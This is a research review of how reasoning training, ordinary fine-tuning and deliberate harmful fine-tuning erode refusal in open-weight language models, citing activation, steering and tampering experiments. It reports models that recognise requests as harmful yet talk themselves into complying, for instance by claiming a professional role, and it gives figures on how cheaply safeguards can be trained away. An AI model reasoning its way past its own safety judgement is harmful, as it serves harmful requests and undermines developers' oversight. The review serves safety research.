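They also argue that the models can still identify harmful requests. In more than 85 per cent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning traces. When asked directly whether StrongREJECT's requests were safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 per cent of the time. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because StrongREJECT has no harmless requests, so it doesn't test whether the models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

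### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach then examined the internal activations of s1.1-7B. They looked for two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with perceiving a request as harmful. They obtained each by comparing the starting model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to help with everything or to decline everything. If hₗ is the model's activation at layer l and vₗ is the direction at that layer, the projection score is

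⟨hₗ, vₗ⟩ / ‖V‖,

where V joins the direction vectors from all layers, so that scores from different layers are comparable. A higher score means that the activation contains more of the trait.

At the last token of a harmful request, before the trace begins, s1.1-7B had a strongly positive compliance score in its later layers, while the original Qwen model had a strongly negative one. Reasoning training had therefore shifted the model toward compliance before it wrote anything. This fits the finding in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that a model's state at the first token of its trace predicts fairly well whether it will refuse.

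The harmfulness scores at the same point are harder to interpret, because one way of calculating the direction suggested that the model represented the requests as safe, and another suggested that it represented them as clearly unsafe. Yong and Bach therefore can't tell from these scores how reasoning training changed the model's initial assessment of a request's harmfulness. But in the trace they followed sentence by sentence, perceived harmfulness dropped at the self-jailbreaking sentences under both calculations.

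To test whether the sentences caused this drop, they ran a counterfactual experiment on 102 hand-labelled cases. They stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and made it regenerate that sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it, leaving the earlier text unchanged.

| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
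| Regenerated | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

This is good evidence that the excuses shift the model's internal state. But the experiment measured activations, not answers, so it doesn't show how many harmful answers would have been refusals without the excuses.

Yong and Bach did examine the model's answers in a steering experiment. When they steered its activations towards higher perceived harmfulness right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals. Steering against the compliance direction also increased refusals. Increasing perceived harmfulness can therefore restore refusal, but strong enough steering might do so regardless of what had caused the model to comply.

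Self-jailbreaking, in which a model makes excuses for complying with a harmful request, is also not enough by itself to produce a harmful answer. When Yong and Bach retrained the model with 50 safety examples in the training data, it refused more than 95 per cent of StrongREJECT's requests, yet about 37 per cent of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. The retrained model also had a lower compliance score than s1.1-7B. The most likely explanation is that reasoning training makes a model more willing to comply, and its own excuses then increase that willingness.

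### Reasoning training does not always weaken safety

The loss of safety after harmless training is less general than Yong and Bach's results on nine models suggest. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which harmless reasoning data made a chat model less safe while its reasoning held steady or improved. They used LoRA to train several models on reasoning traces that DeepSeek's models helped produce, and one on MetaMathQA, a set of worked mathematics solutions in which the reasoning isn't marked off as a separate trace.

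| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | SafetyBench (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 → 20.3 | 69.1 → 57.9 | 4.2 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 → 25.3 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 10.4 → 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, first run | 7.0 → 6.3 | 82.9 → 82.7 | 13.3 → 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, second run | 7.0 → 4.7 | 82.9 → 83.2 | 13.3 → 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7 → 5.0 | 71.1 → 63.1 | 11.7 → 6.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.0 → 30.7 | 68.5 → 35.8 | 26.3 → 2.9 |
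| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10.0 → 12.7 | 69.1 → 66.6 | 4.2 → 0.4 |

Only the two smaller Qwen models, when trained on the reasoning traces, met the definition. Ministral's harmful compliance fell slightly, but it also lost most of its mathematical ability, so its result is weak evidence about safety. Training on MetaMathQA made Qwen2.5-3B slightly less safe, and that run failed to qualify only because the model's reasoning also got worse. The 14-billion-weight model is the best counterexample, since it became no less safe in either run and its GPQA score rose by 6 to 8 points. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, because Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

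Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies. After further training, its harmful compliance was 25.3 per cent in one study and 80.2 per cent in the other, where the trained model was called s1.1-7B and had seen a tenth as many examples. Zhu and colleagues used different requests and counted an answer as harmful only if it scored 3 or higher. They also trained with LoRA, which did less damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments. These differences could account for much of the gap, but nobody has tested them one at a time.

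Zhu and colleagues think safety suffers because improving a model's reasoning also shifts the activations that govern refusal. They extracted one direction in the model's activations that separates refusing from complying, and another that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. In the layers where safety-related activations changed most, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.13, where −1 means opposite and 0 means unrelated. Moving toward correct reasoning therefore also moves the model slightly away from refusal. Requests with larger shifts also tended to show larger safety losses, but the correlation was moderate in the smaller model (0.48) and weak in the larger one (0.28).

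Their remedy, the safety-direction penalty, discourages this shift during training. For each layer l in a chosen set M, let dₗ be the distance that training has moved the activation along the safety direction. The training loss becomes

L = L₀ + γ · (1/|M|) · Σ dₗ²,

where L₀ is the ordinary loss and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring dₗ penalises movement either way along the direction. With the penalty, harmful compliance after reasoning training was 10.0 per cent for the 3-billion-weight model and 11.3 per cent for the 7-billion-weight one, about where they started or slightly better. The method needs examples of refusal and compliance to find the direction, but no safety examples in the training data.

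This method lowered GPQA scores by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger, compared with ordinary reasoning training. The larger model also became safer mainly by using extended reasoning less often, which partly defeats the purpose of training it to reason. Penalising seven layers of the smaller model failed because the shift persisted in later layers, so the group had to extend the penalty to fourteen.

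Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found smaller differences in newer models. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-3B, gave unsafe responses to 15.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 10.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. OLMo 3 has a reasoning version and an ordinary chat version, both built from the same pretrained model. The reasoning version gave unsafe responses to 7.6 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests and the chat version to 3.9 per cent. The pretrained model did so for 39.0 per cent, so a model can learn to reason and still be fairly safe. Latif and colleagues caution that the versions differ in their training data and objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

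Users can turn reasoning on or off in Qwen3 without changing its weights, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe answer rate by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across four model sizes, though the rise in the largest model could have been due to chance. At least in these models, reasoning before answering makes only a modest difference.

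### Losses from ordinary task training

Most developers who modify an open model want it to do a particular job. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of specialisation affected safety in ten models before testing their own repair method. Even the original models complied often because the 1,000 test prompts were jailbreaks.

| Original model | New purpose | Harmful compliance (%) |
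|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian | 40.5 → 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical consultation | 54.2 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Financial reasoning | 69.4 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Role play | 58.1 → 74.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning and science, in Chinese | 25.7 → 58.0 |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2 → 39.9 |
| Gemma 2B | Japanese | 22.0 → 26.3 |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 34.0 → 38.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.1 → 70.7 |
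| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 50.9 → 61.1 |
| Average | | 44.5 → 53.8 |

Nine of the ten models became less safe. The average rise was 9.3 percentage points, or 6.8 points without Phi-4-mini. Because these were finished models rather than controlled training runs, the comparison can't separate the effect of a specialisation from that of the particular data and settings used to train it. It also doesn't cover plainly worded requests, which the original models might have refused much more reliably.

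Controlled experiments on simpler tasks give a similar average. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) trained five models on four tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and judging whether a review is positive. Harmful compliance rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, but the results varied widely by model and task. Learning to classify reviews raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmful compliance on one set of requests from about 34 to 61.5 per cent, while learning to answer yes-or-no questions lowered Llama-3-8B's from 40.7 to 35.6 per cent.

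### How likely is an accident?

Researchers disagree about whether well-meaning developers are likely to make a model harmful by accident. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study of task-specific training that concluded this is unlikely. They suspect that the study used models with unusually strong safety training and low learning rates, so they ran a broader test, training chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on seven tasks, each at two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten.

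The higher rate substantially increased the safety loss in all three models and on most of the tasks. Mistral, which complied with 65.5 per cent of harmful requests before any training, became considerably less safe even at the lower rate. The higher rate also generally gave better results on the task itself. A developer who tries several settings and keeps the most accurate model without testing for safety may therefore choose one of the least safe.

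Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also blame aggressive training settings for much of the damage. If they are right, a careful developer can avoid much of it. Guo and colleagues' LoRA results partly support this, since training on 100 harmless examples left both released models slightly safer. But 5,000 examples raised the released Llama model's harmful compliance from 6.2 to 44.8 per cent, and a dataset of that size is ordinary for a new task.

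The evidence mostly favours DataRx's side of the dispute. Some loss of safety seems common in ordinary use, but a collapse like those in Guo and colleagues' full-weight experiments depends heavily on the model and the training settings. Nobody has surveyed how developers train their models, so it is unknown how often such collapses happen.

### Safety-tuned reasoning models remain almost untested

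No one appears to have published a test of SafeChain, STAR-1 or RealSafe-R1 models after later harmless training. The nearest experiment, in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), used a model that had learned during pretraining to write regular safety reflections. Its rate of complying with harmful requests stayed near zero after harmless fine-tuning. However, the researchers had mixed about 30 examples from the model's earlier training data into the new dataset. They also changed the prompt format between training and testing to make the model less likely to forget its reflections. The result shows what a developer who takes steps to preserve safety might achieve, but it is little evidence of what happens when someone downloads a model and trains it without thinking about safety.

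Guo and colleagues' chat models give some reason to doubt that the published safety fine-tunes would stay safe after harmless further training. Those chat models also had excellent safety scores after extra safety training, but training all their weights on a hundred harmless examples undid most of the improvement. Safe reasoning might last longer, because a model that has learned to examine a request in its trace has another chance to notice the harm. It might also disappear sooner, because training on new mathematics traces directly changes how the model reasons. RealSafe-R1's weights are public, so a group with modest computing resources could test this by training the model on harmless data and repeating the original safety tests.

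## Why can a model stop refusing while still recognising harm?

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Yong and Bach's reasoning models labelled nearly every StrongREJECT request unsafe when asked directly, yet they answered most of them. Researchers have proposed several explanations of where refusal fails, and have tested them on different kinds of model:

| Explanation | Models tested | Trained further after safety training? |
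|---|---|---|
| Refusal fades at the end of the trace | Reasoning models, including two RealSafe-R1 models | No |
| Refusal fades at the first token of the trace | Distilled R1 models | No |
| Compliance outweighs refusal in the last layers | Chat models | Yes |
| Stock refusals are isolated habits | Chat models | Yes |
| The safety data resemble the later data | Chat models | Yes |

None of these experiments further trained a safety-tuned reasoning model, so explaining how such a model loses its safety requires combining the two kinds of evidence.

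### A drop at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked refusal through the trace with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. If h is the activation at some token, the probe gives a refusal score of

σ(wᵀh + b),

where training sets w and b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The group trained the probe on 256 examples. The refusals came from harmful requests and the ordinary answers from harmless conversations. The probe classified more than 95 per cent of held-out examples correctly.

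In the less safe models, the score rose during the trace and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the trace. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop there, so the marker alone doesn't cause it. Cutting the trace short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

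The probe may partly detect harmful topics, because all its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and all its examples of ordinary answers came from harmless ones. The high scores in the middle of a trace, before the drop, could therefore mean that the model had recognised harm without intending to refuse.

To find what lowers the score, Yin and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They passed each head's output at the cliff through the probe separately and found that a small share of heads pushed strongly towards compliance. Disabling 3 per cent of the heads brought harmful compliance below 10 per cent. This is causal evidence that those heads contribute to harmful compliance, but the test used harmful requests, so the models may also have become more likely to refuse harmless ones. The researchers also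 warn that disabling heads can damage other abilities.

They then used the cliff to choose safety training data. From 40,000 examples they took the 700 with the largest fall between the plateau and the end of the trace. Training on these cut the 8-billion-weight distilled R1 model's harmful compliance on JailbreakBench from 32.0 to 5.0 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the full dataset. So few examples would hardly be enough to teach the model what harm is, so it probably recognised harm already. But the result is weak evidence that selecting by the cliff finds the best examples, because the main comparison includes no random set of 700, and STAR-1 achieved similar results with 1,000 examples chosen in a completely different way.

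### A drop at the first token

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places the failure at the start of the trace instead of the end. The study compared distilled R1 models with ordinary chat models from the same families. It extracted a vector associated with refusal from each layer of each chat model, then measured how strongly both models' activations aligned with these vectors at each token. The refusal signal was fairly similar in the two models while they processed a harmful request. At the first token they generated, it stayed strong in the chat model but dropped in the reasoning model.

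G₋₁ is the gap between the two models' signals just before the first token, and G₀ is the gap at the first token. The group measured the drop as (G₀ − G₋₁)/m, where m is the average size of the four signals. They also tested forcing the trace to begin with the word "Safety" and, separately, adding the refusal vectors to the activations at the first token only. The last three columns show harmful compliance on StrongREJECT.

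| Distilled R1 model | Drop at first token (%) | Unchanged (%) | Trace begins with "Safety" (%) | Refusal vectors added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 20 | 49.2 | 20.1 | 15.0 |
| 8B | 189 | 37.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 14B | 100 | – | – | – |

A single word at the start of the trace more than halved harmful compliance in both models, so how the trace starts clearly affects the outcome. It is less clear that the measured drop in the signal makes the models unsafe. The 7-billion-weight model had by far the smallest drop, yet it complied more often than the 8-billion-weight model. However, its developers built it from a mathematics version of Qwen, so the ordinary Qwen chat model is an imperfect comparison. The 8-billion-weight model's signal also dropped on harmless requests.

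The opening words of responses may explain part of the drop. The distilled models began the vast majority of their responses to harmful requests with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. Chat models often start a refusal with "I'm sorry", so a measure built from their refusals could fall simply because reasoning models start differently.

Yin and colleagues report a strong refusal signal through most of the trace, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that it collapses as the trace starts. The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, because both groups studied the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 models. But one group used a trained probe that reads the last layer, while the other averaged over all layers and compared the result with a chat model.

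Both could be right if the refusal signal falls at the first token, recovers as the trace discusses the harm, and falls again at the closing marker. The gradual climb that Yin and colleagues saw fits this sequence. Yang and colleagues also found that preventing the early drop kept the signal higher for the rest of the trace, which fits less easily. Applying both groups' measures to the same traces would show whether the signal drops once or twice, but neither group did this.

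### When compliance outweighs refusal

Unlike those two studies, Guo and colleagues modified safety-trained models and observed them fail. They used the chat models from the previous section that stopped refusing after training on 100 harmless examples. They argue that this training leaves a model's internal signs of harm intact but breaks "safety routing", their term for the link between those signs and the answer.

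Their first test decodes a model's activations at each layer as if that layer were the last, which shows which words the model would favour at that stage. For layer l, they computed the margin

mₗ = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word).

In a Llama model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, refusal words began to outscore compliance words near the output, which favoured refusal. After further training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal words' scores still rose through the layers, but the compliance words' scores rose earlier and ended higher.

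The group then copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9 per cent of the safe model's margin. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change, but this result is weak evidence of where the damage arose. Almost nothing happens between the final layer's output and the choice of word, so copying that output should transfer nearly the whole margin wherever the damage began. Copying earlier layers had smaller effects, which is more informative because it suggests that later parts of the damaged model still push it towards compliance.

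A simpler experiment gives better support. The group made the damaged models begin their answers with an apology, without changing any weights. Harmful compliance fell from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the one with 256. The apology gave the models no new information about harm, so both must have kept much of their ability to refuse. But it might also make them refuse harmless requests, so the result doesn't prove that they could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

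Guo and colleagues also estimated how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights, they averaged ggᵀ over 100 harmful requests, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. Moving the weights a small distance α in the most sensitive direction changes refusal behaviour by about ½λα², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of this average. Training on 100 harmless examples raised λ by a factor of 11.2 in part of the final layer, but raised the equivalent figure for answering science questions by a factor of only 1.2.

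The group thinks this is why refusal collapses long before general knowledge does. But the rise in λ could equally be an effect of that collapse. The gradient g tends to be large when a model assigns a refusal low probability, so λ should rise in almost any model that has stopped refusing.

Guo and colleagues have stronger evidence against a rival explanation from earlier researchers, who blamed particular harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety. They picked the examples with the least conflict, expecting these to interfere least, but the examples still badly damaged Llama's refusals. Under one of their two rankings, these examples did more damage than random ones to the model with 10,000 safety examples, at 70.6 against 63.4 per cent. A model can therefore lose most of its safety without much conflict, though conflict may still affect how much it loses.

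### Stock refusals as isolated habits

How a model learned to refuse may also affect how easily it stops refusing. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that", quickly and loses it easily in later training, because the refusal barely depends on the request and is unlike the rest of what the model writes. Half of Llama-3-8B's responses to 1,000 harmful requests began "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless requests appeared in about 1 per cent of responses.

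Their alternative is natural safety targets: training answers that explain the specific harm in a request in the model's usual style. (They abbreviate the method to NEST, but it has nothing to do with NeST, the neuron-tuning method from Behrouzi and colleagues.)

In the first experiment, the group trained a model to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal, an unrelated but fluent sentence, or natural safety targets. The model learned both fixed strings almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and produced them for new harmful requests too. It never matched the natural targets nearly as closely. This shows that a model can learn a refusal the way it learns any constant string. However, the contrast with natural targets is partly due to the measure, which counts overlapping words. A model can reproduce a fixed string exactly but is unlikely to match the wording of a particular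 explanation.

Next, they compared gradients, which give the direction in which each training example pushes the weights and how strongly. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each gradient and the gradient of the stock refusal.

| Training answer | Loss | Gradient size | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed string | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
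| Fixed explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural safety target | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The stock refusal pushed the weights eight times as hard as the natural target, and about as hard as an irrelevant sentence. A fixed explanation fell in between, so an explanation that isn't fitted to the request achieves only part of the reduction. The measurement covers four harmful prompts and only the model's output layer, and it doesn't show what happens during later training.

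In the main experiment, the group trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the answers to the harmful ones. They then trained every model on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after this second stage. "Chat model's answers" are the usual responses of the chat version of the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of the non-harmful rate that remained, calculated from the group's results.

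| Model | Stock refusals | Chat model's answers | Natural safety targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 (50%) | 46.5 → 63.8 (68%) | 28.8 → 58.7 (58%) |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 (18%) | 18.3 → 73.2 (33%) | 10.5 → 70.1 (33%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 (35%) | 37.7 → 68.7 (50%) | 35.1 → 60.6 (61%) |

Models trained on natural targets were the safest both before and after the second stage. On Qwen, however, their harmful rate rose by 30 percentage points, compared with 26 for models trained on stock refusals. Models trained on natural targets kept a larger share of their initial safety than those trained on stock refusals in all three cases, but a larger share than those trained on the chat model's answers only on Llama. Much of their advantage over models trained on the chat model's answers therefore comes from starting safer, and models lost a great deal of safety under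 every method.

The difference was clearer when the second stage was school mathematics. Llama's refusal rate fell from 60.6 to 16.2 per cent with stock refusals and from 67.7 to 34.2 per cent with natural targets. Before this training, the two versions refused 9.2 and 9.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, so the natural targets hadn't simply made the model refuse everything.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of style, length and relevance to the request. Refusals averaged 71 words for the model trained on natural targets and 17 for the model trained on stock refusals. A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating style. For each request, the researchers sampled 50 responses from one model and chose a safe one as the preferred answer for training. After later harmless training, the harmful rate was 58.6 per cent when they chose the safe responses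 most predictable to the model, 61.0 per cent when they chose safe responses at random and 65.8 per cent when they chose the least predictable safe ones. Style seems to matter, but only by several percentage points.

If the same holds for reasoning models, ThinkSafe should outlast STAR-1, because its self-written examples are much more predictable to the model being trained. These experiments included no reasoning models, so this is only a prediction.

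### Does similar data do more damage?

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that safety is more fragile when the safety data resemble the data a developer later trains the model on. From 7,774 harmful requests and safe responses, they selected three sets of equal size for each later task: the examples whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to those of the task's examples, the examples with the lowest, and a random selection. They trained Llama-2 models on one of these sets along with general instructions, then on the task.

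These are the percentages of harmful responses after the final stage, for sets of 5,000 safety examples and for the full dataset:

| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7B, summarising chats | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 13B, general instructions | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| 13B, summarising chats | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

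The least similar data always gave the safest result of the three selections, but usually by only a few points. The largest difference, 10.3 points, is small compared with the total rise of about 60 points in the same models. Part of that difference may have existed before the later training, since the 13-billion-weight models started at an average of 16.7 per cent across tasks with the most similar data and 10.3 per cent with the least similar.

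The results also did not always follow the predicted order. With only 1,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-weight model gave harmful responses more often after later training on general instructions if its safety data were chosen at random (56.3 per cent) than if they were the examples most similar to the later task (48.3 per cent). Using all the safety data worked better than any selection in the table, so discarding examples because they resemble the later task would probably reduce safety overall.

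Hsiung and colleagues changed which harmful requests went into the safety data and took all the responses from one chat model, while Zhang and colleagues kept the requests and changed the responses. A developer could combine their advice, even though it seems contradictory, by choosing varied requests and answering them in the model's usual style, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, but neither choice prevented large losses.

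### Does the written trace cause the refusal?

Safe reasoning could protect a modified model only if the trace influences what the model does. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that a model's state at the first token of the trace largely predicts refusal. It also tested the influence of the later text. The researchers sampled eight traces per request from four open reasoning models, cut each trace off at several points, and generated eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of those eight responses that refuse, then 4q(1 − q) measures their disagreement. It is 1 when half refuse and 0 when all or none do.

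After the first fifth of a trace, the average was already below 0.2, roughly the value when 95 per cent of responses agree. The outcome is therefore mostly settled by then, although the first fifth may itself help to settle it.

The researchers also looked for swings in the traces, from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance or the reverse. Depending on the model, 15 to 34 per cent of traces contained one. To measure each swing's effect, they generated 100 final responses from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. Between 71 and 92 per cent of swings made no statistically significant difference. The rest nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the swing, so genuine deliberation does occur, but rarely.

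The same paper offers a way to interpret the plateau that Yin and colleagues found. In all four models, the activations behind eventual refusal and eventual compliance were harder to tell apart in the middle of the trace than at the start or end. If the same is true of the distilled R1 models, a high refusal score mid-trace probably reflects recognition of harm more than a decision to refuse.

The reasoning trace still affects safety. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* reports that skipping it made a distilled R1 model much safer. Yang and colleagues found that the opening word alone can have a large effect, so the beginning of a trace seems to influence the outcome far more than most of the later reasoning.

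In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied chat models trained by deliberative alignment, in which a stronger reasoning model reasons from written safety policies and the chat model learns to do the same without seeing them. They sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single attempt, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe answers still tended to contain reasoning, so learning to write a safety trace had not made the chat models reliably safe.

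This variation is consistent with the finding that outcomes settle early. Pathmanathan and Huang started a new trace for every response, so a model could begin well on one attempt and badly on the next. The other experiment compared responses that shared the beginning of a trace.

The student's activations at the last token of a response were also closer to those of the same model before safety training when the response was unsafe. Sampling eight responses and picking the one with the least similar activations reduced harmful compliance by 28 to 35 per cent on average across three sets of requests, compared with taking a single response. Reinforcement learning after the safety fine-tune didn't remove the pattern. Pathmanathan and Huang infer that the original model's unsafe habits survive beneath the new reasoning. If they are right, later training may only need to bring those habits back,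 but they didn't test this by training the students on new tasks.

Evidence suggests that published safety fine-tunes mostly change how readily a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested six training methods, including STAR-1 and ThinkSafe, on its four reasoning models. On a set of difficult requests, ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9 to 30.9 per cent but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0 to 44.6 per cent. STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, raising harmful compliance from 26.5 to 71.7 per cent and cutting refusals of harmless requests from 44.9 to 14.8 per cent. Neither method consistently increased the number of swings in the trace that affected the answer.

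## How much does it cost to remove safety by deliberate fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning away an open-weight model's refusals costs very little. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of technical safeguards for such models, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate that even if a model could withstand thousands of steps of harmful training, running those steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This estimate is rough, and the true cost depends on the model's size. It also excludes the work of collecting harmful examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say it is unclear whether that work is much of an obstacle, but the experiments below suggest it isn't, since several needed fewer than 300 examples. Many users don't have to pay anything, because other people have already published thousands of language models fine-tuned to disable their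 safeguards.

The cost of removing a model's safety training doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. The model may stop refusing but also lose much of its ability, or it may answer every request without knowing anything dangerous.

### Searching for the worst outcome

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how harmful each of 21 open-weight models could become. The models have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights and come from the Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Eight are base models, which have only been pretrained. Eight are the post-trained versions released for conversation, and five are copies of one Llama chat model with added defences.

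The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Two train the model on harmless text from books, to imitate accidental damage. Six train it on harmful examples, and one manipulates its internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights. The damage from fine-tuning depends heavily on the settings, so the group ran each kind of training on each model 40 times with different settings and reported the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT's rubric.

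A run counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10 per cent of its original value. Qwen3-8B, which started at 59 per cent, had to stay above about 53. When the researchers dropped this limit, the search often picked models that looked very harmful but had become nearly useless. Qwen3-8B fell to 18 per cent, where guessing among the ten options would score about 10. StrongREJECT can miss this kind of damage because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong, so without the limit the benchmark would partly measure how badly training can damage a model.

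Even with the limit, all 21 models, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. For comparison, a model that complied with every request and earned 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness would score 0.75. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

These are worst cases, and someone who made a single attempt might do less damage. But 40 attempts would cost only 1,200 dollars, assuming 30 dollars each. The choice of method made little difference. The most damaging kind of harmful training averaged 0.84 across the models, and the least damaging averaged 0.76. LoRA averaged 0.81, compared with 0.82 for updating all the weights. LoRA did far less damage than full training in Guo and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, but that protection seems to disappear when the data are harmful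 and someone searches for effective settings.

Training on harmless book text also made the models more harmful, with little loss of ability. For the Llama-3 chat model with 8 billion weights, harmfulness scores averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of training and 0.85 after the harmful kinds. The search again picked the most harmful of 40 runs, which no well-meaning developer would do, so 0.35 is closer to what an unlucky developer would get than to a typical result.

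### Post-training and size offer little protection

Hossain and colleagues found that post-training, which usually includes safety training, made Qwen3 slightly harder to tamper with but Llama-3 easier. Under harmful tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version. The Llama-3 chat models generally ended up more harmful than their base versions, most clearly at 1 billion weights and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

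The separate parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain the difference. After harmful tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15 per cent of requests, compared with 9 per cent for the base model, and its harmful answers were a little less specific. The 8-billion-parameter Llama chat and base models both refused 10 per cent, but the chat model wrote slightly better answers. Learning to follow instructions apparently made the chat model more useful for harmful requests too. These differences are small and come from only two model families, so they don't show that post-training has a consistent effect on tamper resistance.

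A model can also score low because it is less capable. After harmful tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model gave worse answers.

The group also tested two larger models, making 30 runs for each kind of tampering:

| Family and kind of tampering | 8 billion weights | Larger model |
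|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, harmful LoRA training | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3, most damaging kind overall | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |
| Llama-3, harmful LoRA training | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |

The LoRA results for the larger models came from fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that larger models resist such fine-tuning better.

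Nearly all of this evidence comes from base and chat models. The post-trained Qwen3 models can write a reasoning trace, but TamperBench has no separate score for traces.

### Harmful fine-tuning of distilled R1 models

There is less direct evidence on reasoning models. Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025), in *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, report that an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model complied with 2 per cent of harmful requests before brief training on 240 examples and 96 per cent afterwards. They tested this one reasoning model on 100 requests and call the results preliminary. Sampling error with 100 requests is several percentage points, far too small to explain the change.

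The starting figure is more doubtful. Lee and colleagues found that the same model complied with 52.3 per cent of HarmBench's requests before any safety training. Xu and colleagues left out copyright requests, judged the responses by hand and discarded those in which the model misunderstood the question. These choices may explain part of the difference, but the 96 per cent figure is probably more reliable than the size of the rise.

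Before the fine-tuning, the model usually recognised harm early in its reasoning trace and moved towards a refusal, although some traces still contained harmful details. Afterwards it rarely considered safety, and when it did, later reasoning overrode the concern. In some traces it claimed to have a profession, such as cybersecurity expert, much like the excuses that Yong and Bach found after training on harmless reasoning.

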